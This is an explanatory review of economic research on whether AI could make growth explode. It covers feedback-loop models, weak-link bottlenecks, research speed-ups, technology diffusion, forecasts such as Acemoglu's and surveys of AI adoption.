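The simulation depends heavily on how hard software research is. If β_S were 1.5 instead of 1, the sum would be 0.99, and the same automation would not produce an explosion. Economists have tested the software loop but have not settled which value is closer. The 13% threshold depends more on hardware, which contributes 5 of the 7.54. If chips were as hard to improve as software (β_H = 1), the threshold would rise to 28%. Chips may become harder to improve as they approach physical limits, but 28% is still far from full automation.

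The most important assumption in the baseline model is that σ equals 1, which means that tasks only people can do never become a bottleneck, however far the others advance. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough, but this requires a further condition that the 13% figure does not include.

The equations also assume that every gain feeds back immediately, but a better chip design cannot help until someone manufactures the chip. Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time, and shows that growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each trip took at least a year, growth could still be faster than exponential, but output would be finite at every date. The six-year figure is therefore better evidence that growth would accelerate sharply than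 that it would become infinite.

### Three loops in AI development

A related argument concerns AI progress alone. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) consider three feedback loops in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a note for the research group Forethought. AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or control robots that build more chips. They estimate how likely each loop is to make AI progress accelerate once AI does all the work involved.

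| Loop | Chance that it is enough by itself | Chance together with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 50% | |
| Chip design | about 65% | about 75% |
| Chip production | about 80% | about 90% |

The researchers put r for software at around 1, which is why the chance is about even. For chip design, they start from an r of about 5, counting all research inputs. They lower it to 3 because mental work makes up perhaps 60% of those inputs, then double it to 6 because better chips let developers train more capable models as well as run more copies. They reduce it again to about 4 because the easy improvements come first. Some experts believe current chip technology is nearing fundamental limits, so the researchers conclude only that r for chip design is comfortably above 1.

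The argument is simplest for chip production. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so r is about 1 before any improvement in technology. Better robots raise r further. Scarce raw materials would lower it, although innovation has so far more than made up for scarcity.

As in the explosion condition, the loops' values of r add up, so a combination can accelerate even if no single loop does. But the loops are not independent. If greater intelligence does little to speed up research, for instance, all three are weak. The note's combined percentages are therefore lower than they would be for independent loops, where the chance that at least one was enough would be 82.5% for software and chip design and 96.5% for all three.

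These are rough judgments, and the researchers say they are less confident in them than in their other work. The judgments also leave out regulation and other human obstacles, so the overall chance of acceleration is lower. The researchers expect any acceleration to end when r falls below 1 near physical limits, which would make it the steep part of an S-shaped curve.

### Data from everyday work

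AI systems may need experience as well as research. Much of what people know about their jobs is not written down, so these systems may have to learn it from records of the work. Trammell and Korinek point out that even a huge number of virtual researchers could then run short of information from the real economy. But a larger economy produces more of that information, which creates another feedback loop.

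*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models this loop without any researchers. Every task produces data as a by-product, and the data make machines better at that task. Better machines take over more tasks and produce more, which generates more data. Data last forever in the model, but each addition helps less than the last.

If the stock of machines is fixed, automation may be fast at first but eventually becomes very slow. The share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time, so each halving takes longer than the last. People keep some tasks that machines can do because machines are still too expensive or inefficient at them. Data that are useful in several tasks give automation a one-time boost without changing its long-run speed. Strong links within an automated core, such as software, can delay the spread of automation because machines then earn more in the core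 than elsewhere.

The result changes completely when the economy can build more machines. A simplified version shows why. Let D be the stock of data and let each machine produce D^η, where η is between 0 and 1. Once machines do nearly everything, output is K·D^η, and each unit of output adds a unit of data. If people reinvest a share s of output and machines do not wear out, K is eventually about s·D, so

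dD/dt = K·D^η ≈ s·D^(1+η)

This is the hyperbolic equation with p = 1 + η, so growth explodes for any η above zero. Farboodi and colleagues prove the full result for an economy where machines wear out and households choose how much to save. It holds even if tasks are strong complements, because the growing supply of data and machines eventually automates all of them. Wages stop growing in the long run because the spread of automation cancels the gains from higher productivity.

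Data-driven growth does not require r to exceed 1, but it depends on two strong assumptions, that data will keep improving machines without limit and that machines will eventually be able to do every task. The proof also leaves out land and energy. In Trammell and Korinek's model, scarce resources can stop growth from accelerating even when machines do all the work.

### What proponents concede

Economists who developed these models also list ways the loop could fail. Aghion and colleagues note that machines might never manage some essential tasks. They also suggest that research may get harder because people can master only so much existing knowledge, a limit AI might overcome. But if research gets harder because few good ideas are left to find, they write, AI would not change that.

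They are similarly careful about superintelligence. In one of their examples, an AI system improves its own thinking until its intelligence becomes infinite. Output need not become infinite too, because producing goods also requires physical tasks. Output explodes only if the system can also keep finding better ways to do those tasks, which the laws of physics may prevent. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, but power plants have improved only modestly and economic growth has not accelerated. If tasks are complements, the essential tasks that improve slowly are weak links, which limit total output however much the others improve.

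The history of automation also counts against setting σ to 1. Aghion and colleagues observe that if σ is 1, growth and capital's share of income should both rise as machines take over more tasks. In the United States both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century, despite continuous automation. With σ below 1, they can reproduce this stability if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Growth is then steady, and workers still earn about two thirds of income even as their share of tasks shrinks towards zero. This is a serious problem for the 13% threshold, because the model behind it sets σ to 1.

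More researchers might not help much either. Bloom's estimates give only the ratio of λ to β, which could be the same whether both numbers are high or both are close to zero. Trammell and Korinek describe an extreme case in which experiments must be run one after another. Growth then has a ceiling, and adding machine researchers only brings the economy closer to it. The ceiling could rise if better technology made the experiments faster, but they think economists can only speculate about how much.

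Incentives could also stop the loop. A firm pays for research because it expects to profit from an invention until a better one replaces it. If inventions arrive ever faster, that period and the profit both shrink towards zero. Aghion and colleagues show that growth can taper off in this way when machines do one stage of research but people must still do another. Trammell and Korinek add that many standard models of this kind already treat capital as the only input to research, yet growth in them does not explode. Something other than a lack of researchers limits growth in those models, so an unlimited supply of machine researchers does not remove the limit.

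Proponents also accept that the economy shows little sign of the change so far. Labour and capital are still complements, and growth is not rising. Trammell and Korinek reply that if the explosion begins in research, ordinary economic data would give almost no warning. That is fair, but it also means such data can offer little support for the theory in advance.

An earlier review, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), found most of the main objections unlikely to be decisive. It concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but that high confidence was unwarranted. The open questions included how strictly governments would regulate AI, which physical bottlenecks would appear, how fast automation would spread and how much superhuman abilities would be worth. The strength of the feedback is also uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*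 (2026) still leaves to future work an estimate of the condition for self-sustaining acceleration that includes economic feedback. It proposes surveys and field experiments inside the leading AI laboratories to measure the key parameters better.

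## The view that the tasks left to people hold growth back

Charles Jones helped build the models in which automated research makes growth explode, but expects any acceleration to take decades. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now gives a person about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. American income per person has grown about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, engines, antibiotics, computers and the internet all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate.

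Many of these inventions also automated some research, for instance through better instruments. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), a summary of the essay by the managing editor of the journal that published it, quotes Jones on this point. So machines have long helped people find new ideas, and growth has stayed near 2%.

In slides for a May 2026 talk, Jones suggests that growth might have slowed without these inventions, and that AI may only keep it at 2% for a while longer. He considers this pessimistic explanation possible but expects more from AI. He thinks it will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, but over thirty years rather than five.

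### Weak links and Baumol's cost disease

Jones attributes the slow pace to weak links, the essential tasks that improve slowly. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and what hypothesis to test. If 17 of a chain's 20 links become infinitely strong, the other three still determine how much it can carry. Michael Kremer gave this idea its standard form in his 1993 "O-ring" theory, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, although the rest of the shuttle worked.

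The same reasoning applies to a single job. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would soon read scans better. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more. Jones attributes this to the effect Hanson described, in which cheap scan reading makes radiologists' other work more valuable. He thinks a machine that takes over 75% of a job's tasks can raise the worker's pay, but that one that takes over all of them lowers it, and he gives Uber drivers as an example.

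The economist William Baumol described the effect on a whole economy in 1967. Suppose factory workers produce more every year while barbers give the same number of haircuts a day. Factory wages rise, so barbershops have to pay more to keep their staff, and haircuts become expensive compared with factory goods. People still want haircuts, so a growing share of their spending goes to barbers and a shrinking share to factories. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. It slows growth because an industry's productivity gains add to overall growth in proportion to its share of spending. An industry that improves 10% a year adds five percentage points to growth when it receives half of all spending, but only one point when it receives a tenth.

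Something similar has happened to computers. Their share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. The share fell because prices fell faster than use rose, as we would expect if the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1. The rise in the 1990s could also fit a σ below 1, if firms were moving so many new tasks onto computers that the extra use outweighed the falling prices. Still, one input is weak evidence of how easily the economy's tasks in general can replace one another.

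### The gain from perfecting part of the economy

Jones and Christopher Tonetti, also an economist at Stanford, quantify these ideas in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They begin with an extreme case in which machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes.

Let X be what those tasks produce and N what all other tasks produce. Total output Y follows the standard formula

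Y^(−e) = a·X^(−e) + b·N^(−e), with e = (1 − σ)/σ

The constants a and b measure the importance of the two groups. When σ is below 1, e is positive, so each term gets smaller as its group produces more. If X becomes infinite, the first term disappears. In competitive markets, a group's share of income equals its term's share of the sum. So if the perfected tasks used to earn a share s of all income, a fraction 1 − s of the sum remains:

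Y_new^(−e) = (1 − s)·Y_old^(−e)

Raising both sides to the power −1/e gives the gain:

Y_new / Y_old = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy. Jones and Tonetti use a share of one third for cognitive work, assuming that half of all wages pay for tasks a person could do remotely on a computer.

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
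|---|---|---|---|
| Software (s = 2%) | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Cognitive work (s = one third) | 19% | 50% | 238% |

They regard 0.3 as the most realistic value, and their draft of March 2026 rounds that gain for cognitive work to 18%. At σ = 1 every gain in the table would be infinite. The choice of σ therefore matters more than the power of the machines, which is infinite in all six cases. The published version of Charles Jones's essay also gives a gain of 19%, but for automating half of the economy's inputs. That result matches a σ of 0.2, whereas at 0.3 the same automation would raise output by 35%.

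Jones and Tonetti base their value of σ on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. One review of those studies finds an average elasticity of 0.3, while two recent papers find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Firms in these studies can give more tasks to machines when wages rise, which makes replacement easier. The estimates are therefore upper limits on σ, which measures substitution between the tasks themselves. They are good evidence that σ is below 1, but they do not show whether it is 0.2 or 0.5.

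The formula also assumes that displaced workers stay idle. If everyone who did cognitive work moved into the remaining jobs and did them equally well, output would rise by about 48% at σ = 0.3, not 19%. Few economists would expect the move to be that smooth, but some workers would move. The software figure is also low because it covers only the tasks that software performs today, and AI that writes cheap software could extend its use to many others.

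### How much of past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti then use the same framework to explain past growth. In their model, either a person or a machine can do each task, and the tasks complement one another. A firm switches a task to a machine when the machine's cost falls to that of a person, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises afterwards, because machines improve faster than people.

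The growth of TFP then has two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' lead

The baseline is how fast people get better at the tasks they do, plus any general progress such as better products. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve than people. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, the annual figures are

1.2% ≈ −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

The baseline is this low because automation concentrates workers on fewer tasks. Output per worker, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew 2.3% a year. Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. With σ at 0.3, concentrating people on the remaining tasks would by itself raise adjusted output per worker by 2.4% a year (1.7% divided by 0.7). That leaves no growth to attribute to people getting better at their tasks. Jones and Tonetti find this believable. They doubt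 that a graduate today, without a computer, is much better at writing essays or inverting matrices than a graduate in 1950. Official figures already count the spread of education as additional labour, so it does not appear in TFP.

The calculation puts the baseline at no more than −0.1% and the machines' lead at no less than 3.6 percentage points, provided that machines tend to take over tasks that use a lot of labour. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as chess, are often easy for machines, while walking and seeing are hard to automate.

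They also calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks. Private business would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth up to 2023. The tasks that machines already did would have become so cheap that capital earned almost none of the economy's income, compared with an actual 42% in 2023, and further improvements to those machines would have hardly mattered. If machines had instead stopped taking over new tasks in 1987, retail and software would have lost half of their later TFP growth, motor vehicles 57% and the computer industry 20%. These figures assume that research on machines would have continued as before, although firms unable to automate anything new would probably have invested in something else.

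The lost growth in private business is 1.0 percentage point a year, which is most of TFP growth but only about half of the 2% growth in income per person. This may be why *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, puts automation's share of past economic growth at "around half".

All of these results depend on estimates from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which Jones and Tonetti used because no official statistics record which tasks machines do. The tool listed at least 100 essential tasks for each industry and estimated how much of each one machines did in different decades. In private business, the simple average of these estimates rises from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti have not yet repeated the exercise often enough to measure its error. Splitting one automated task into five entries would also raise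 the average, so it depends on how finely the list divides the work.

In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the main "weak link" in their results. In their March draft, halving the estimated rate at which machines took over tasks shrinks machines' lead over people from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1 and raises the baseline from −0.1% to 1.1%. Nearly all past growth would then have come from better workers and general progress. Changing σ weakens the result much less. With σ at 0.1, the freeze still removes at least 57% of TFP growth, and at 0.5 it removes more than all of it. The finding that automation drove past growth is therefore only as reliable as ChatGPT's estimates, which nobody has checked against an independent count.

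### Two simulations of the next decades

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add the economic feedback loop, in which higher output funds more research. In their model, the new ideas improve machines, which take over more tasks. They set r to one third, in line with Bloom's estimate.

They run the model with two sets of numbers. In the version that continues past patterns, a 1% increase in the stock of ideas makes machines 4.13% better, which reproduces machines' 3.6-point lead in private business. In the other version, the same increase makes machines 9.96% better, so that machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, where their lead is 9.5 points. In both versions, it makes people 0.5% better.

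The strength of the feedback, which they call Φ, is

Φ = r × (0.5 + 0.57·m)

Here m is 4.13 or 9.96, and 0.57 is the ratio of capital's long-run share of income to labour's. Φ plays the same role as the sum in Davidson and colleagues' condition, so growth explodes if Φ is above 1, even without a rising population. Φ is 0.95 based on past patterns and 2.06 in the computer-like version.

With Φ at 0.95, growth accelerates but does not explode. It reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is just 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the very long run, growth approaches Φ/(1 − Φ) times population growth, or 19% a year if population grows 1% a year. The economy takes so long to reach that rate because machines must first remove nearly all of the weak links.

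In the computer-like version, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti stress that even this is slow. A single equation with the same feedback and the same initial growth would reach infinity in about 23 years, while the model with weak links takes about 40. But the simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate. Its dates therefore describe an economy in which all machines began to improve like computers in 2020. A later start would delay the explosion.

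The distant future depends on the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti consider three possibilities:

- Machines eventually do everything. Growth explodes, and all income goes to the owners of capital.
- People always do 3% of tasks. Growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve, and nearly all income goes to workers.
- The share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Capital's share of income stays near its present level, and Φ decides whether growth explodes.

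Their examples of tasks that people will probably keep for decades include calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Even if people kept 5% of tasks forever, infinite productivity at the other 95% would raise output about 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3. If past patterns hold, the three paths are almost identical for the next 75 years, so for several decades no one could tell from growth data which one the economy is following.

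The near-term results have been fairly stable across versions of the paper, but the long-term ones have not. In the January draft, Φ was above 1 even in the scenario based on past patterns, and growth eventually rose to at least 5% a year in every scenario. Yet the additional income by 2060 was 19%, not far from the later figure of 13%. Charles Jones's slides from May show slightly faster growth in the past-patterns scenario than the March draft does. If Moore's law applies to all machines, the slides show growth of 13% in 2040, up from nearly 10% in the March draft.

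An approximation from the March draft explains why the long run is so uncertain:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + 1.7%/(1 − σ)) / 3%

The 1.7% is the pace at which machines take over human tasks, and the 3% is the economy's total growth rate. At σ = 0.3 the result is close to 1. At 0.2 it is 0.88, and long-run growth would be about 7% a year. At 0.5 it is 1.3, so growth would eventually explode even if machines kept improving only as they have in the past. All three values of σ are plausible, so the simulations provide much stronger support for the claim that weak links delay an acceleration than for any figure for its final size.

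The delay also depends on how fast machines reach the remaining tasks. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts much of the model but predicts general-purpose robots around 2030 and growth of at least 30% by 2040.

### Bottlenecks within research

Faster research is supposed to start the feedback, but research has weak links of its own. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University and another author of the explosive-growth models, studies them separately. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats a research project as a set of tasks that complement one another and asks how much faster it moves when machines improve at some of them. The project has a fixed budget. If the perfected tasks used to take a share s of that budget, progress speeds up by a factor of

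(1/(1 − s))^(1/(1−σ))

This is the earlier formula with a larger exponent. The exponent is larger because a laboratory can take the money it saves and spend it on the tasks that still hold it back.

Machines, buildings and materials account for about a third of research spending. At σ = 0.5, infinite productivity at all the tasks they perform would make research 2.25 times as fast. But AI cannot replace a particle accelerator or a microscope. If AI made productivity infinite at only half of those tasks, research would be 1.44 times as fast.

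AI has a much larger effect when it also automates the researchers' work. The next table assumes that all machines are infinitely productive and σ is 0.5.

| Share of researchers' tasks that AI takes over | Speed of research compared with today |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

A tenfold speed-up therefore requires AI to do slightly more than half of researchers' tasks, however intelligent it is. The required share rises to about 60% if machines become 100 times as productive as today's, and to about 80% if they become ten times as productive. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has imagined millions of AI geniuses working in a data centre at 10 to 100 times human speed. By Benjamin Jones's calculation, they would not speed up a field tenfold if most of its researchers' tasks cannot be done inside a computer.

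The numbers again depend on the value of σ. In earlier work, Benjamin Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found a typical value of about 0.5. They inferred it from differences among the people in research teams, so it may not describe how people's tasks combine with machines' tasks. Benjamin Jones also points out that his computer does in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced at anything like that pace. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, solved one important step in drug design without making the whole process much faster.

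He expects the gains to differ widely between fields. Very capable AI could speed up pure mathematics and software design enormously, because they consist almost entirely of thinking. Drug development and particle physics, which depend on experiments, would gain less. The factors in the table describe only the initial effect. If ideas get harder to find, part of the acceleration fades as the field advances.

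Even if research sped up in a few fields, the slower parts of the economy would still limit growth. Benjamin Jones calls this a double bottleneck, because slow tasks hold back each field and, by Baumol's reasoning, the slowest fields matter most for the growth of the whole economy. A tenfold rise in economic growth would require AI to overcome the bottlenecks in most areas of research, not just in those where it works well.

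His conclusion leaves room for AI to have a large effect. Productivity growth of 1.8% a year multiplies living standards about 15-fold over 150 years, compared with almost 50-fold at 2.6%. An acceleration of less than one percentage point, far too small to count as a singularity, would still transform people's lives within a few generations.

### Why harm may come sooner than benefit

Charles Jones thinks that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring its dangers forward. Output rises substantially only after machines have strengthened nearly every link, whereas an attacker needs to break only one. In his example, an AI system that is superhuman at software engineering might add little to total output while people still do most other work, but a criminal could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

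The companies that develop AI do not bear most of this risk, so he expects them to spend too little on reducing it. Government agencies often value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American output per head. He thinks spending $100 billion a year on safety, or a third of 1% of American output, is easy to justify, and says a tax on AI chips could pay for it. He acknowledges that this simple calculation ignores how much the spending would reduce the risk.

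His argument works better for some attacks than for others, because an attack is also a chain of tasks. Someone who wants to release a dangerous virus must still obtain materials and do skilled laboratory work, and these steps are weak links because failure at any one of them can stop the plan. But a cyberattack is mostly computer work, so AI could take over nearly all of it long before machines can do most of the economy's other tasks.

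## The view that adoption sets the pace

Even without weak links, growth can lag if people are slow to use machines for tasks they can already do. Diffusion, the economists' term for a technology's spread from first use to general use, took decades for earlier technologies. If AI spreads as slowly, its abilities could improve very quickly without a matching rise in growth.

The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which they consider transformative. They expect AI's economic effects to take decades even if its abilities keep improving fast. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that a disappointing or impressive new model should therefore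 not change anyone's opinion of their view.

### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from an invention to its economic effects into four stages. The examples in the table come from slides by Narayanan.

| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Experiments, especially on people and organisations |
| Products | An AI code editor | Making the product reliable and safe |
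| Early adoption | People creating simple apps with AI | Learning what the tool is good for and changing habits |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Changing firms, professions and laws |

A product can fail even if its method seems to work. The medical software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that looked accurate in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors who had already spotted the sepsis.

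Developers also gain experience slowly where errors have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software allows more driving and more driving provides better data. But their development took over two decades because developers could expand each round of testing only as far as safety allowed. Since AI systems must also learn the unwritten parts of office work, each industry, and sometimes each firm, may need its own period of trial and error.

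Adaptation is the least predictable stage, because it often requires many organisations to change together. American air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks are obvious. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) discuss drug development, where AI may find promising compounds faster but clinical trials still take years. They ask whether computer simulation and different regulation could shorten the trials.

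The argument applies better to AI's benefits than to its dangers. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt the technology.

### Hybrid corn and the S-shaped curve

Adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve. A few people try the technology, use rises quickly as others see it work, and it levels off once most of those who would benefit have switched. Zvi Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted such curves to the spread of hybrid seed across the United States. In the logistic form he used,

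share of land in use = ceiling / (1 + e^(−b·(t − m)))

Here t is the year, m is the year when use reaches half its ceiling, and b is the slope, which measures the speed of adoption. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/b years. Iowa had a slope of about 1, so its farmers made most of the switch in roughly four years. At half that slope, the same change would have taken nearly nine years.

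Profit explained much of the difference in adoption between areas. Hybrids raised yields by a similar percentage in most places, so farmers with good land gained more bushels per acre, and they switched faster. Seed companies also went first to places where they could sell the most seed. They had to breed separate hybrids for local conditions, which is partly why Alabama started about a decade after Iowa. Griliches's later article *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960) also covers the delay before adoption began. Serious research on hybrid corn started in the first years of the twentieth century, but large-scale commercial use came only in the early 1930s.

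The curve describes adoption better than it predicts it. Early growth is almost exponential whatever the ceiling, so no one can tell from early figures how far a technology will spread. Griliches later wrote that he was not entirely happy with a curve in which use depends only on time. He had also tried a model in which the speed of adoption depends directly on profitability, which can change as the technology improves.

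Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured delays on a much larger scale in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), which covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, although newer technologies spread faster. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that the delays in poor and rich countries had converged, while the gap in how intensively they used the technologies had widened. AI reached most countries almost at once over the internet, but a short delay before first use is weak evidence of how much people will use it.

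### Why the gains come late

Even widespread use may not raise productivity at first. The economic historian Paul David explained why in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), using the example of electrification. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. The large productivity gains came in the 1920s.

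A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts connected the shaft to each machine. When owners first bought electric motors, they often replaced only the engine and kept the shaft and belts, so they gained little. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the rest, and use light single-storey buildings instead of tall ones packed around the shaft. But these changes required new factories, and owners had little reason to scrap old ones that still worked. David found that growth in electric motor capacity statistically accounted for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing total factor productivity (TFP) in the 1920s.

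Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described a related effect on productivity statistics in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a day. It adopts AI and assigns ten of them to redesign its procedures. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity falls 10%, although the ten workers are creating something of lasting value. When the redesign is complete, they return to production and the firm makes 120 units a day. Measured productivity rises 33% from its low point. Part of that rise is the return on the redesign, but statisticians never counted the redesign as an investment, so they attribute its return to TFP. Measured productivity is too low at first and too high later, which gives the curve its J shape.

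After correcting for such hidden investment in computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that American TFP in 2017 was 15.9% above the official level. They inferred the investment from firms' stock market value, which also reflects investors' hopes. Kristina McElheran, Brynjolfsson and colleagues offered more direct evidence in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), a study of manufacturers that adopted AI before chatbots became common. Productivity fell after adoption, especially at older firms, but early adopters later grew faster. Flat productivity alone would not support the theory, because productivity would also stay flat if the technology were useless.

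### Acemoglu's forecast of 2024

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist, produced the best-known low estimate of AI's effect in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI changes by the average cost saving on those tasks. For example, if a tenth of all costs come from tasks that AI makes 20% cheaper, total costs fall by 2%.

For the share of tasks, he started from a 2023 study, which implied that AI could affect about 20% of them by value. Another study suggested that using AI would be profitable within ten years for 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. For the saving, he averaged two early experiments with chatbots. One found a gain of 14% in customer support and the other a gain of 40% in writing, so the average saving in labour was 27%. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by about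 14.4%. The result is

19.9% × 23% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

That is the TFP gain over the whole decade, or less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu then lowered it to about 0.53%, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Output would rise more because firms would also invest more. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his range for that increase as 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years.

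This is now an old forecast, and its inputs have moved upwards:

- **Exposure.** Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same framework but counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities. It finds that AI could substantially affect about 40% of GDP, and projects that productivity and output will be 1.5% higher by 2035.
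- **Profitability.** The 23% came from a study of computer vision, not language models, and it depended on the cost of AI systems at the time. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of running a language model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.
- **Cost saving.** Both experiments tested chatbots from 2022 or earlier, which answered questions or drafted text. Current AI systems can carry out long tasks with little supervision.

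If AI affects 40% of tasks, half of those are worth automating, and their cost falls 21%, the gain would be 4.2% over ten years. That is six times Acemoglu's figure, but only about 0.4% a year.

The formula leaves out the channels that the explosive-growth models rely on. It adds up cost savings on existing tasks, which is a one-time gain with no feedback, so it cannot produce a singularity. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu presents his estimate as AI's whole effect on the economy after setting aside the most important ways AI could affect it. The objection is fair if AI speeds up research or creates valuable new products.

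### How much people and firms use AI

Adoption figures vary widely because they measure different things. Access is nearly universal in rich countries, but regular use is much less common, and measured gains are smaller still.

In an August 2024 survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, which reports later rounds of the survey, puts the share at 5.7% in August 2025, up from 4.1% nine months earlier. Workers reported time savings equal to 1.6% of all work hours. A Gallup survey at the end of 2025 found that 12% of American employees used AI at work every day and 26% used it at least a few times a week, while 49% never did.

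Surveys of firms disagree even more. In August 2025 the US Census Bureau found that 9.7% of firms used AI, up from 3.7% two years earlier. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that about 70% of firms used AI. The Census survey includes many very small firms, and at that time it asked only about using AI to produce goods or services. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and more than 80% of firms reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

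The best evidence on measured gains comes from Denmark. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, links surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. Users saved about 3% of their working time on average. Acemoglu's calculation uses 27%, but that figure covers only the tasks that AI helps with. Adoption had no detectable effect on earnings or hours.

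Some of the delay may be easy to remove by changing the product rather than waiting for users to learn. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on a given day, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's guide. Use rose sharply once GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically.

These surveys mostly predate the strongest current systems, so they describe an early stage of adoption. More recent accounts are impressions rather than measurements. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life". The technology scholar Lee Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, thinks people are adopting it as they usually adopt new technology, by hearing about it and learning from early adopters what it can do.

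### Prescriptions in Utah

Institutions can set the pace directly. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients. It can choose only from a short list of treatments for the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that physicians review its work in three stages:

1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
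2. Up to the 500th patient, physicians review the AI's decisions afterwards.
3. After that, they check a sample each week.

The system could write prescriptions without a doctor from the first day, but the pilot saves little medical labour until the third stage. A more capable model would not shorten the reviews. Their length depends on the number of patients, so a popular service would finish them quickly.

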